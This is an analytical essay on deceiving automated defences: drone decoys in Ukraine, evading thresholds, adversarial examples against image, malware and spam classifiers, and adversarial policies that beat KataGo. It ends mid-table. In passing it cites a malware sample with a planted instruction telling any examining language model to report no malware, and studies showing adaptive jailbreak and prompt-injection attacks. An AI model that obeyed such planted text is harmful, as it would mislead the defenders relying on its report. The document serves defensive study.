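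Decoys' share of launches seems to have changed little in the first half of 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) gives 6,583 launches for April, of which 4,335 were strike drones, so about 34 percent were decoys. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) gives an estimate of 30 to 40 percent for May. More recent official figures don't allow the same calculation, because the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) combines ordinary Shaheds with two decoys, the Gerbera and the Parodiya, in a single total of 4,455.

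The effect of the decoys is harder to establish. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025) describes a strategy of saturation and reports that close to 20 percent of drones were hitting their targets, well above the previous year's share. Anokhin's figures for single nights seem to conflict with this, since 40 to 50 percent sometimes got through in raids of 100 to 200 drones, but only 4.8 percent of 519 did on the night of 26 to 27 December 2025. Anokhin explains that large raids are mainly meant to exhaust the defences so that the far more expensive missiles can get through. Many targets also lie close to the front or the border, which shortens the drones' flight and makes interception harder whatever the size of the raid. A better measure would be the number and type of interceptors that Ukraine fires at decoys, which none of these counts include.

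A decoy drone uses up only the weapons that defenders are willing to fire at drones. Russia launched about 150 ballistic missiles in October 2026, according to 24 Канал's *У Повітряних силах вражені кількістю запущених Росією дронів і ракет упродовж жовтня* (2026), and the defence ministry lists only 11 as intercepted. The air force attributes this to a shortage of PAC-3 interceptors for its Patriot batteries. Decoys would have caused that shortage only if crews had been firing PAC-3s at them, and there is no sign of this in the figures. Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* also reports that some Gerbera decoys can carry explosives, so shooting at one is not always a waste.

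Some of the deception in Ukraine is aimed at people. Russia has fitted Shaheds with mock-ups of the R-60 air-to-air missile, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister thinks they are meant to frighten aircrews and draw interceptor units. The trick is plausible because Russia had already put real R-60s on some drones. Decoys have fooled Russian forces too. The Snake Island Institute describes Russian footage of a strike drone hitting a dummy M777 howitzer. Newer dummies have heated barrels and launchers that imitate the smoke of firing. The institute thinks fully automatic decoy recognition is not yet possible and human judgement is still decisive, though it is clearly fallible too.

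An attacker can make a defender waste its defences without deceiving the defender, as happened when American warships in the Red Sea shot down Houthi drones with interceptors that cost about a hundred times as much. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the ships "lost the exchange while winning every engagement". The price ratio alone doesn't show that firing was a mistake. For example, a $2 million interceptor is worth using against a $20,000 drone that has a 5 percent chance of causing $100 million of damage, because the expected damage is $5 million. The ships' main difficulty was that the Houthis could keep sending cheap drones for longer than the navy could comfortably replace its interceptors. The crews had few cheaper weapons with enough range, so they made much the same choice as a fixed rule would have.

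Russia's Banderol, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile used against Ukraine, costs a tenth as much as a Patriot interceptor, according to Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, and can carry twice the explosive of an ordinary long-range drone. A rule that reserved Patriots for expensive targets would let the Banderol through despite its large payload.

Lasers improve the cost ratio, but Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that a laser can engage only one target at a time and must hold its beam on each one for seconds. Decoys would then waste the defender's time, which may be just as scarce as money.

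On computer networks, attackers have used false alerts to waste the attention of human operators. An intrusion detection system watches traffic and raises an alert when something matches a known pattern of attack. In March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, a program that generated floods of false alerts. The software raises these alerts as its designers intended, but the person reading them can't keep up. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) explains that the channel between the system and its operator has a fixed capacity, which bogus alerts can fill. Analysts can then no longer tell real attacks from false ones, according to *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013).

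### Staying below the threshold

A threshold prevents a defence from being deployed unnecessarily, but attackers can avoid triggering it by staying below the threshold. Many login systems, for example, block an account after a set number of failed attempts. In late 2023, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into Microsoft's corporate email. They had tried passwords on a limited number of accounts and only a few times on each, so the failures never reached the volume that would have triggered a block. The threshold was only part of the problem, because the account they entered through belonged to an old test system without two-step login.

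Lowering a threshold would catch more attackers but also block more legitimate customers. *Internet Protocol Black Holes*, a 2005 paper, mentions a rule that treats more than ten connections from one address as a sign of attack. Video streaming and other heavy but legitimate traffic can set off rules of this type.

People also have thresholds for suspicion, which tend to rise with each false alarm. During 1973, Egypt repeatedly called up reservists and held exercises near the Suez Canal. Israel partially mobilised that spring, which was costly, and no attack came. When Egypt made its final preparations in the autumn, Israeli intelligence mistook them for another exercise, and the attack on 6 October surprised Israel. The officers of USS Stark, who were used to Iraqi aircraft flying past, made a similar mistake on a much smaller scale.

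A threshold can also determine how much of the decision a machine makes. General Michael Guetlein, who manages the Golden Dome programme, has said that its command system can keep a human in the loop for everything in peacetime and move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated, and what would happen once an adversary learned what triggers the change. The adversary might keep an attack small enough to leave the slower human procedure in place, or stage a large but harmless alarm to trigger an automatic mode whose flaws it already knew.

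### Making the defence reveal itself

On 9 June 1982, Israel attacked Syria's surface-to-air missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley in Lebanon. It first sent drones that looked like attacking aircraft on radar. Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired at the drones. The emissions revealed the batteries' positions, and Israeli forces struck with radar-seeking missiles, ground-launched weapons and aircraft while some launchers were empty. By most accounts, they destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries in about two hours and lost no aircraft to them.

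Human operators decided to switch on the Syrian radars. Their decision was reasonable, since a crew that keeps its radar off during a real air raid cannot defend anything. Israel succeeded because it could predict this reaction. It had spent months photographing the sites and recording their signals, and the Syrians had left many batteries in place long enough for this to be useful. An automatic system ordered to track and engage any approaching aircraft would presumably have switched on the radars too, but sooner and at every site at once.

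Decoys over Ukraine may serve a similar purpose. Anokhin lists video reconnaissance among their tasks, and Militarnyi reports that some carry reconnaissance equipment. A battery that fires at such a drone uses up an interceptor and may reveal its position. The standard objective has no term for that exposure, so a planner would have to add a penalty for each launch or each minute of radar use to account for it. Over many raids, the tracks that the defence ignores also show an attacker roughly where the firing threshold lies.

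### Turning the defence on its owner or a bystander

An intrusion detection system only raises alarms, while an intrusion prevention system also acts on them, usually by dropping the suspicious traffic. *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* (2019) calls this the only difference between the two, and gives reasons for keeping people in the decision despite the loss of speed: acting on a false alarm can cut off a lot of legitimate traffic, a customer may have to pay for extra capacity deployed on its behalf, and in rare cases the response is a counter-attack, which could hit the wrong party.

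An attacker can cause such errors deliberately. Corona, Giacinto and Roli (2013), in *Adversarial attacks against intrusion detection systems*, point out that detection systems are part of the infrastructure they protect, so the adversaries they are designed to detect may attack them too. *Internet Protocol Black Holes* describes one way this can happen. Some internet providers respond to a flood of traffic by diverting everything to or from the suspected machine into a "black hole", where it disappears. If an attacker forges traffic so that it seems to come from an innocent machine, the provider's scanner may blacklist that machine, and the provider's own defence then cuts it off.

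A case of this type occurred in the autumn of 2024, when somebody sent suspicious traffic with the forged addresses of servers belonging to Tor, a volunteer-run anonymity network. Recipients' systems, many of them automated, sent complaints to the companies hosting the servers. A few servers went offline for a time, and volunteers had to convince their hosting companies that they had done nothing wrong. The disruption ended after investigators traced the forged traffic to its source in early November. The damage was limited, partly because a complaint, unlike an automatic block, gives the hosting company a chance to check.

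Milder responses also reduce the harm an attacker can do by provoking a defence. *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* suggests that a filter could slow down traffic it cannot classify confidently, or give it lower priority, instead of discarding it. The drawback is that some hostile traffic still gets through.

Online platforms let users report content that breaks the rules, and use software to sort the reports and sometimes to act on them. In December 2021 Meta, the owner of Facebook, removed a network in Vietnam whose members had tried to silence activists and other critics of the government by filing false reports against them, in some cases thousands against one target. A rule that suspended any account after a certain number of complaints would be very easy to abuse in this way, which is why platforms say they judge the content and not the number of reports. Human moderators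 can also be fooled by false reports, especially if they have only seconds to review each one.

Police have been deceived in this way without any automation. On 28 December 2017, a hoax caller told the emergency services in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage, and gave a stranger's address. Officers surrounded the house, and one of them shot dead Andrew Finch, who lived there and had come to the door. Senator Ruben Gallego has warned that military systems could be provoked into friendly fire. In both settings, the attacker exploits the defender's readiness to act on an unverified report, and automation makes this worse mainly by removing the time to verify it.

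### Why a predictable rule costs more

An example from game theory shows how an attacker can exploit a predictable defender. The defender can guard one of two sites, worth 3 and 1. The attacker strikes one of them and succeeds only if it is unguarded. If the defender always guards the more valuable site, the attacker learns this, strikes the other and gains 1 every time.

Suppose the defender instead chooses at random each time, guarding the valuable site with probability q. An attack on that site then gains 3 × (1 − q) on average, and an attack on the other gains q. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender does best by making them equal. This requires q to be 0.75, which makes the average loss 0.75 whichever site is attacked. That is a quarter less than the loss from always guarding the valuable site, and it requires no extra defences. The strategy works even if the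 attacker knows q, as long as the attacker cannot predict each individual choice.

This last condition is strict. If the defender guarded the valuable site on three days out of four and the attacker obtained the timetable, the attacker would gain 1 on three of the days and 3 on the fourth. The average loss would be 1.5, which is twice the loss with true randomness and more than the loss of 1 from always guarding the valuable site. The odds also matter, because randomising beats the fixed rule only if the defender guards the valuable site more than two thirds of the time. Guarding each site half the time also gives an average loss of 1.5. People are unlikely to randomise this well unaided, judging by the predictable habits of the players in Aref and colleagues' experiment.

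In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using software called ARMOR to randomise where it placed road checkpoints and dog patrols, weighting the odds by the value of the possible targets.

The same reasoning could apply to choosing which radar to switch on or which doubtful track to inspect more closely. Randomising would not help much against saturation. In the decoy example, the defender already can't tell missiles from decoys, so firing at six of the eight tracks at random lets through the same 1.12 missiles on average as firing at the first six, unless the attacker can control the order of arrival. In that case, the attacker could raise the figure to 2.08 by sending the decoys first, and randomising would prevent this.

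Defenders can also change their rules periodically, though attackers adapt quickly. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine expanded its use of interceptor drones in spring 2026 and Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Welsch reports that the share of drones intercepted fell from 90.1 to 86.8 percent between those two months. New rules would not have solved the problem of the jet-powered drones' speed, but the episode suggests that a rule revised once a year would be out of date for most of the year.

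Random behaviour makes a defence harder to test, because a single trial no longer shows whether the system responds correctly. Testers need nearly 290 trials of the same situation to confirm, to within five percentage points, that a system takes an action a quarter of the time, whereas a fixed rule might need only one. Operators may also struggle to tell intended variation from a fault.

A randomised policy is also harder to explain. In the two-site game, an attacker who strikes the valuable site succeeds one time in four and destroys something worth 3. The commander must then explain to the people who lived or worked there why the guard was at the less valuable site that day. The correct answer is that the policy loses less on average, but that may not satisfy an inquiry.

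The legal difficulty depends on what the defender randomises. The laws of war require a force to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military before attacking it, and a random draw cannot replace that check. Choosing at random between two lawful ways of defending a city, or between two patrol sites, is much easier to justify. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users specific reasons for removing their content, so a platform could hardly remove a post because of a draw, though it could use one to decide which reports get a second review. Defenders can partly explain a random decision by recording the draw and its odds, so that investigators can reconstruct the decision later. They would have to keep the method of drawing secret until then, because an attacker who could predict the draws would be as well placed as one who had the defender's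 timetable.

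## Attacks on learned classifiers, in the laboratory and in deployed products

Training sets the thousands or millions of numbers that determine how a learned classifier behaves, and even its developers usually can't state the resulting rule in words. An attacker therefore has no simple threshold to discover. Researchers have still found inputs that mislead many kinds of classifier, but it is much less clear how often these inputs would work against a deployed system.

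### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines evasion as altering an input to a classifier already in use so that the classifier assigns the wrong label. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker inserts or changes some of the training data or tampers with the model itself. In model extraction, an attacker queries a model and uses the answers to work out its structure or its parameters, the numbers set by training.

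Attackers often extract a model to prepare for evading it. They generally cannot make an exact copy, but they can build a model that behaves similarly and practise on it in private. How much the attacker knows about the target model makes a large difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs.

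Poisoning is a particular danger for systems that keep learning in service. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of software that detects attacks on industrial plants, which operators often retrain on recent sensor readings because machinery changes over time. An attacker who feeds false readings into the retraining data can teach the software to treat a later attack as normal. Spammers have tried something similar on Google's Gmail filter by sending it millions of emails meant to distort what it learned.

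A poisoned model can also contain a backdoor, which makes it misclassify any input with a certain pattern or object in it. The model may otherwise perform well, and testers don't know what pattern to try, so an ordinary acceptance test could easily miss the backdoor.

### Why small changes can work

An attacker looking for an adversarial example has to solve this problem:

find d such that ‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

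Here x is the original input, written as a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and f(x) is the label the classifier gives it. The change is d, its size is ‖d‖, and ε is the size of the largest change the attacker can make. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, the second condition becomes f(x + d) = t.

Small changes can often fool a classifier because an input contains so many numbers. A very simple classifier might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by either 0.01 or −0.01, add up the results, and report a missile if the total is above zero. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and one picture of a missile scores 1.5. An attacker who changes every pixel by only 0.02, always in the direction that lowers the total, reduces the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. The new score is −0.5, so the classifier no longer reports a missile, though a person would hardly notice the change.

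Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. A classifier can therefore cope well with rain, dust and camera noise and still be easy to fool deliberately, so tests with random noise are a poor guide to its resistance to attack.

For small changes to the input, neural networks often behave roughly like a sum. An attacker with full access to the model can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. Without that access, the attacker can estimate the direction from the model's answers, and Vassilev and colleagues write that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also develop the attack on a different model and hope that it works on the target.

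Vassilev and colleagues also mention that classifiers may be so sensitive because training rewards any pattern that helps predict the right label, including patterns that mean nothing to people. An attacker could then change one of these patterns without altering anything a person would look at.

Outside the laboratory, the attacker faces further limits. A sticker on a road sign has to work from different distances and angles without looking suspicious, and an altered malicious program still has to run.

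### The stop signs

Chiment's warning about exploitable flaws is based on a study of road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered stop signs so that image classifiers would label them as speed limit signs. They used either a printed poster covering the whole sign or a few black and white stickers designed to look like graffiti or abstract art. Their software searched for a pattern that worked across many photographs taken under different conditions, because a pattern that works on one photograph may fail from a slightly different angle.

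They tested each alteration in photographs taken at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. They also filmed most of the signs from a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier reported the speed limit the attackers chose.

| Classifier | Alteration | Photographs | Frames from the car |
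|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on US signs | Poster | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on US signs | Graffiti-style stickers | 67% | – |
| Trained on US signs | Abstract stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| Trained mainly on German signs | Abstract stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

The first classifier identified an unaltered stop sign correctly every time. The method also worked on everyday objects. A single sticker on a microwave oven made a widely used image classifier label it a phone in 90 percent of photographs.

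These high success rates were achieved under favourable conditions. Eykholt and colleagues built both road-sign classifiers themselves and gave the attack full access to them. The classifier for US signs covered only 17 types. They also cropped every image by hand to show the sign properly. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, success fell to an average of 70 percent for the first classifier and 60 percent for the second, although the classifiers still gave some wrong answer 90 and 100 percent of the time, respectively.

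A real car has to find a sign in the scene before it can read it, and software that does both is called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the signs made by Eykholt and colleagues did not fool such software. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method could fool detectors.

The effect of these errors depends on how the rest of the system uses the classifier's confidence scores. With the abstract stickers, the classifier for US signs never gave the false speed limit more than 79 percent confidence, so a rule that ignored any label below 80 percent would have rejected all of these errors. The other classifier gave the false label at least 86 percent confidence in 10 of its 15 photographs, so the same rule would have let most of its errors through. Such a threshold also rejects some correct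 labels, and an attacker who knows about it can aim for a higher score.

### Cars on the market

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on four recent, commercially available cars from leading brands in the United States, which they borrowed or rented. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five functions to attack. They rebuilt three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and developed each on two publicly available models because they had no access to the cars' own software.

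For each of the resulting 30 combinations, the researchers drove past the altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a parking structure in bright daylight. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.7 percent. The original papers reported that these attacks carried over to unfamiliar models 51.6 percent of the time on average. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8 percent, failed on all four cars. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and both worked in all three trials. One used Eykholt and colleagues' method, which had carried over only 18.9 percent of the time in the original tests.

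The average of 6.7 percent understates what an attacker could do. Someone who owns the same model of car can try all six versions of the attack in private and then use only one that works. One of the five functions was vulnerable to such an attacker, and it failed every time against the right version. Other cars with the same software would presumably fail too.

Wang and colleagues suggest that many attacks failed because the cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there.

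A sign is harder to hide from a car that remembers the signs it has recognised, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise the sign. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 0.9 chance of working at each, the chance that it works at all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Memory makes it easier to get the car to recognise a false sign, because one success is enough. An attack with an independent 0.1 chance of working at each of 20 moments would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

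Successive video frames look alike, so independence is a crude assumption. But Wang and colleagues also recalculated the results of earlier hiding attacks to allow for memory, and some reported success rates of roughly 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less, even for attackers with full access to the model.

Memory cannot explain every failed attack, however, because the one car without it resisted all the attacks and the car that was fooled had it. Many of the attacks probably failed because they did not transfer from the public models to the manufacturers' own.

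Designers of an automated air defence face the same choice. If the system keeps the label "missile" after a single positive reading, a real missile is hard to hide, but a decoy has to look convincing only once. If the system waits for several readings to agree, it is harder to fool with decoys, but real missiles are easier to hide and the decision takes longer.

### Malware and spam filters

Antivirus programs and email filters already decide automatically whether to block something, usually within a fraction of a second. This makes them closer than road-sign classifiers to the automation Chiment has in mind, and researchers have evaded several of them.

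In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber disclosed a flaw in the antivirus software of Cylance, which used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. Attackers could use the flaw to easily disguise existing malware without rewriting it, according to a public warning by the CERT Coordination Center, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The method reportedly worked on about 85 percent of the malicious files tested, while Cylance reported 50 percent in its own tests. Several well-known families of malware evaded detection. The warning noted that finding a working bypass would take little effort, and that even unsophisticated attackers could use the flaw.

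Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components. Within days, the company added a check for tampering when the software extracts features from a file, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific trick and make similar ones harder to find. It doubted that the patch had fixed the underlying problem, and thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from attacks on similar models, as nobody had yet published a successful attack on the patched version. It advised customers to add other layers of protection, such as a separate check on downloads and email.

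The other well-known case from 2019 combined extraction with evasion. Researchers at Silent Break Security used scores that Proofpoint's email filter had written into message headers to train a copy of the filter's model. They then studied the copy to learn what sort of message the real filter would score well. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* records the flaw as affecting versions up to September 2019.

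Proofpoint rated the problem as low in severity. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company explains that the copied model only helps to detect spam and does not help to block viruses, and that the product updates its spam rules every five minutes. It adds that most customers also use a newer engine whose scoring changes in real time and differs for each recipient. A copy of such an engine would soon be out of date. Proofpoint offered settings that customers could change, including an option to leave the scores out of the headers, but announced no change to the model itself.

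MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a still-updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, labels each case as either an exercise or an incident. The Cylance and Proofpoint cases are exercises, as is a 2021 test in which researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked one of the company's own models. The researchers knew which file features the model used but had no direct access to the model, and most of their altered malware still evaded it.

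Vassilev and colleagues write that the Cylance and Proofpoint demonstrations did not lead to attacks by criminals. This is hard to confirm, because a filter that classifies a malicious file as harmless raises no alarm. Investigators may discover the infection much later and never learn why the filter missed the file.

Most of the incidents in the catalogue involve cruder methods. One person filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and got past an automated identity check by wearing wigs in photographs. The fraudster received at least $3.4 million and went to prison. Two people in China collected $77 million after defeating the facial recognition that protected a local tax system.

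In 2020, somebody submitted many slightly altered copies of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that security companies use to share malware samples. MITRE classes this as poisoning, but names neither the culprit nor any product that failed as a result. In 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point found a malware prototype containing an instruction for any language model examining it to report no malware. The instruction did not work on the models they tried.

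### What real attackers do

The wigs illustrate a common objection to this field, which Apruzzese and colleagues used as the title of a paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They looked for people who had used gradients to build a real attack but, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), could not identify any.

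Apruzzese and colleagues drew part of their evidence from a commercial product that detects phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. The product sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

This is good evidence that attackers use simple methods, but weaker evidence that they do not use sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages that the product could not classify confidently, so the analysts would not have seen an attack page that it confidently classified as harmless.

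Attackers face additional obstacles when the classifier inspects network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an outsider doesn't have a deployed detector's gradients and normally can't query it. Traffic features also depend on one another, so changing one may force changes in others or break the connection. The paper argues that the most practical attacks are simple alterations made without any knowledge of the model, and that most defences against gradient-based attacks take a lot of resources and achieve little in this setting.

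The objection offers little reassurance, because attackers often don't need gradients. A gradient shows which changes are worth trying, but an attacker without one can try more changes and keep whatever works. It makes little difference to defenders which way the attacker found a bypass. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker without gradients using the same search procedure as for its gradient attacks, but with random candidate changes.

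The choice of attack depends on who is attacking and how many attempts they get. A fraudster will probably use the easiest trick that works. A state preparing a major attack has more reason to develop a difficult one, and may have captured equipment to practise on. But it cannot easily send a thousand trial queries to an enemy's air defence, since each query might require a drone flight.

A long campaign changes this calculation. Russia launches thousands of drones at Ukraine every month. An attacker on that scale could vary the drones' appearance or flight path and watch which ones an automated defence fired on. It would learn only whether the system fired, not how close the decision was. When the system did not fire, the attacker often could not tell whether the reason was the drone's appearance or a shortage of interceptors. Learning this way would be slow, but it would not require extra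 launches.

### Defences that pass the wrong test

Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. Typically, the developers of a defence test it against known attacks and publish encouraging results. Other researchers then break it with an adaptive attack, which is one designed specifically for that defence.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year, and circumvented seven of them. Many of the defences worked by making the gradient useless to attackers. This stopped attacks that followed the gradient, but the adversarial examples still existed, and the researchers found them by other methods.

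Later work had similar results. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another that bypassed 13 defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks also bypassed language models' defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads).

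These results don't refute Apruzzese and colleagues, who write about what attackers do rather than what they could do. A defence that fails against experts with full access may still stop most criminals. But a buyer cannot conclude that a system will withstand an enemy who studies it just because it passed a test against a fixed list of attacks.

### Hardening and its costs

Adversarial training is among the most promising defences, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers. In symbols, they look for the model parameters θ that solve

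min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

where y is the correct label and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each training example, and the outer part adjusts the model to do as well as possible despite those changes.

If finding each damaging change takes ten steps, and each step needs about as much computing as an ordinary training step, adversarial training needs around eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. It also uses only changes within the limit ε, and a physical object such as a sticker or a decoy may well exceed that limit.

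The hardened model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If hardening raised the false alarm rate from 1 to 3 percent, a radar that tracks 2,000 harmless objects a day would produce 60 false alarms instead of 20. USS Stark's captain said he avoided automatic mode because the gun might fire at harmless aircraft, and crews with a hardened but less accurate system would have more reason to do the same.

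Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and reports the most common answer. For some inputs, this proves mathematically that no change below a certain size could alter the result. But the extra classifications take time. If each takes 5 milliseconds, 1,000 of them on a single processor take five seconds, half the decision window against the fast missile in the earlier example. More processors would shorten this, if the ship or vehicle has room and power for them.

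Formal verification is an attempt to prove how a network will behave for every input within a given range. It takes too much computation for large networks and cannot handle every type of operation that networks use.

Defenders can also compare several sensors, but the benefit depends on how the system combines their readings. Suppose an attacker can fool any one sensor 20 percent of the time, and the sensors fail independently.

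| Rule for declaring a threat | Attacker hides a real threat | Attacker fakes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports it | 20% | 20% |
| Two out of two sensors report it | 36% | 4% |
| Either of two sensors reports it | 4% | 36% |
| At least two out of three sensors report it | 10% | 10% |

Using two sensors makes one kind of deception harder and the other easier. A third sensor helps against both, but it costs money, and the system may have to wait for the slowest sensor or the one with the shortest range.

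The calculation is also too optimistic if an attacker can fool several sensors at once. Ukraine's dummy howitzers with heated barrels, for instance, are meant to deceive thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which models that combine several types of data resisted some attacks, and others in which attackers succeeded by altering all the types of data together.

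Another option is to give the defender a model of how the attacker behaves. Booker and Musman's planner depends on one, but forecasts from such a model made little difference to the people in Aref and colleagues' experiment. Somebody has to build the model and keep it current. An attacker who knows about it can behave predictably for a while and then do something else, which in Leonenko's terms moves the attacker up a degree.

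Frequent updates limit how long an attacker can exploit a weakness, as Proofpoint argued about its spam rules. But they also let the attacker poison the classifier if the updates come from data the attacker can influence. The poisoning attempts against Gmail and VirusTotal both targeted systems that continually learned from new samples. Developers can check new data before training on it, but this takes time and may delay the response to a real change in the attacker's methods.

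### Military systems

There is little public evidence on how well military classifiers would resist these attacks. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, from the US military's research agency DARPA, says that researchers have usually tested the attacks in simulations or under much more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers. It adds that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems therefore remain largely unknown. This gives the sceptics some support, but it also means that the systems' resistance is unproven.

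DARPA's SABER programme is meant to fill this gap by forming a specialised team to attack military AI systems and measure the results. These systems include a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar (a laser rangefinder that maps its surroundings) and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team must consider effects on several sensors and will receive different amounts of information about the system under test. Comparing results across these levels of information could help to determine how much the lack of full access would limit a real attacker.

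The programme appears to have published no results as of December 2026. Only plans and contracts are public. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes taking part in field tests. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes a four-month planning stage followed by a nine-month series of exercises, with repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. If planning began with the February contract, the first series would end in about March 2027.

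## Attacks on agents that choose the response

An attacker can make an agent choose badly by leading it into a situation that its training never covered, even if the agent perceives that situation accurately. The fault is in the agent's policy, so better sensors would not correct it. By contrast, an image classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign has a fault in its perception.

Suppose a network defence agent has learned to restore every compromised machine immediately. An attacker could keep the agent busy by repeatedly breaking into three unimportant machines in turn while working towards a fourth. Every alert would be true, and each restoration would look sensible by itself.

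In practice, it is hard to tell whether a defence failed because of a bad choice or bad information, since most defenders have both problems to some degree. In board games, both players see everything, so faulty sensor data cannot explain a losing move.

### Beating KataGo

KataGo is a free program that plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of them by surrounding them. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search then examines how the game might continue. KataGo learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than the best human players.

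In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. The opponent started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

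The first opponent induced KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early, so that the game ended when the scoring rules favoured the opponent. This worked in 99.9 percent of games. Training the opponent took 0.13 percent as much computing as training KataGo. When the researchers prohibited KataGo from passing early, the same opponent lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the repaired program revealed a more serious weakness. The second opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

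This opponent won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. That much search takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so a defender with seconds to decide could not rely on it.

The winning opponent is a poor Go player that even amateurs beat. It therefore wins by exploiting one specific weakness in KataGo, and people can learn to do the same. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the opponent's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help, according to *Human games*, the project's collection of game records. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

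### Later defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. Versions trained this way learned to beat the original opponent. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further, and it won 47 percent of games against an improved version of KataGo from May 2023.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two later versions of KataGo and two other defences, and found new attacks that beat all of them. One defence was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and the defender. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old design caused the vulnerability.

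| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
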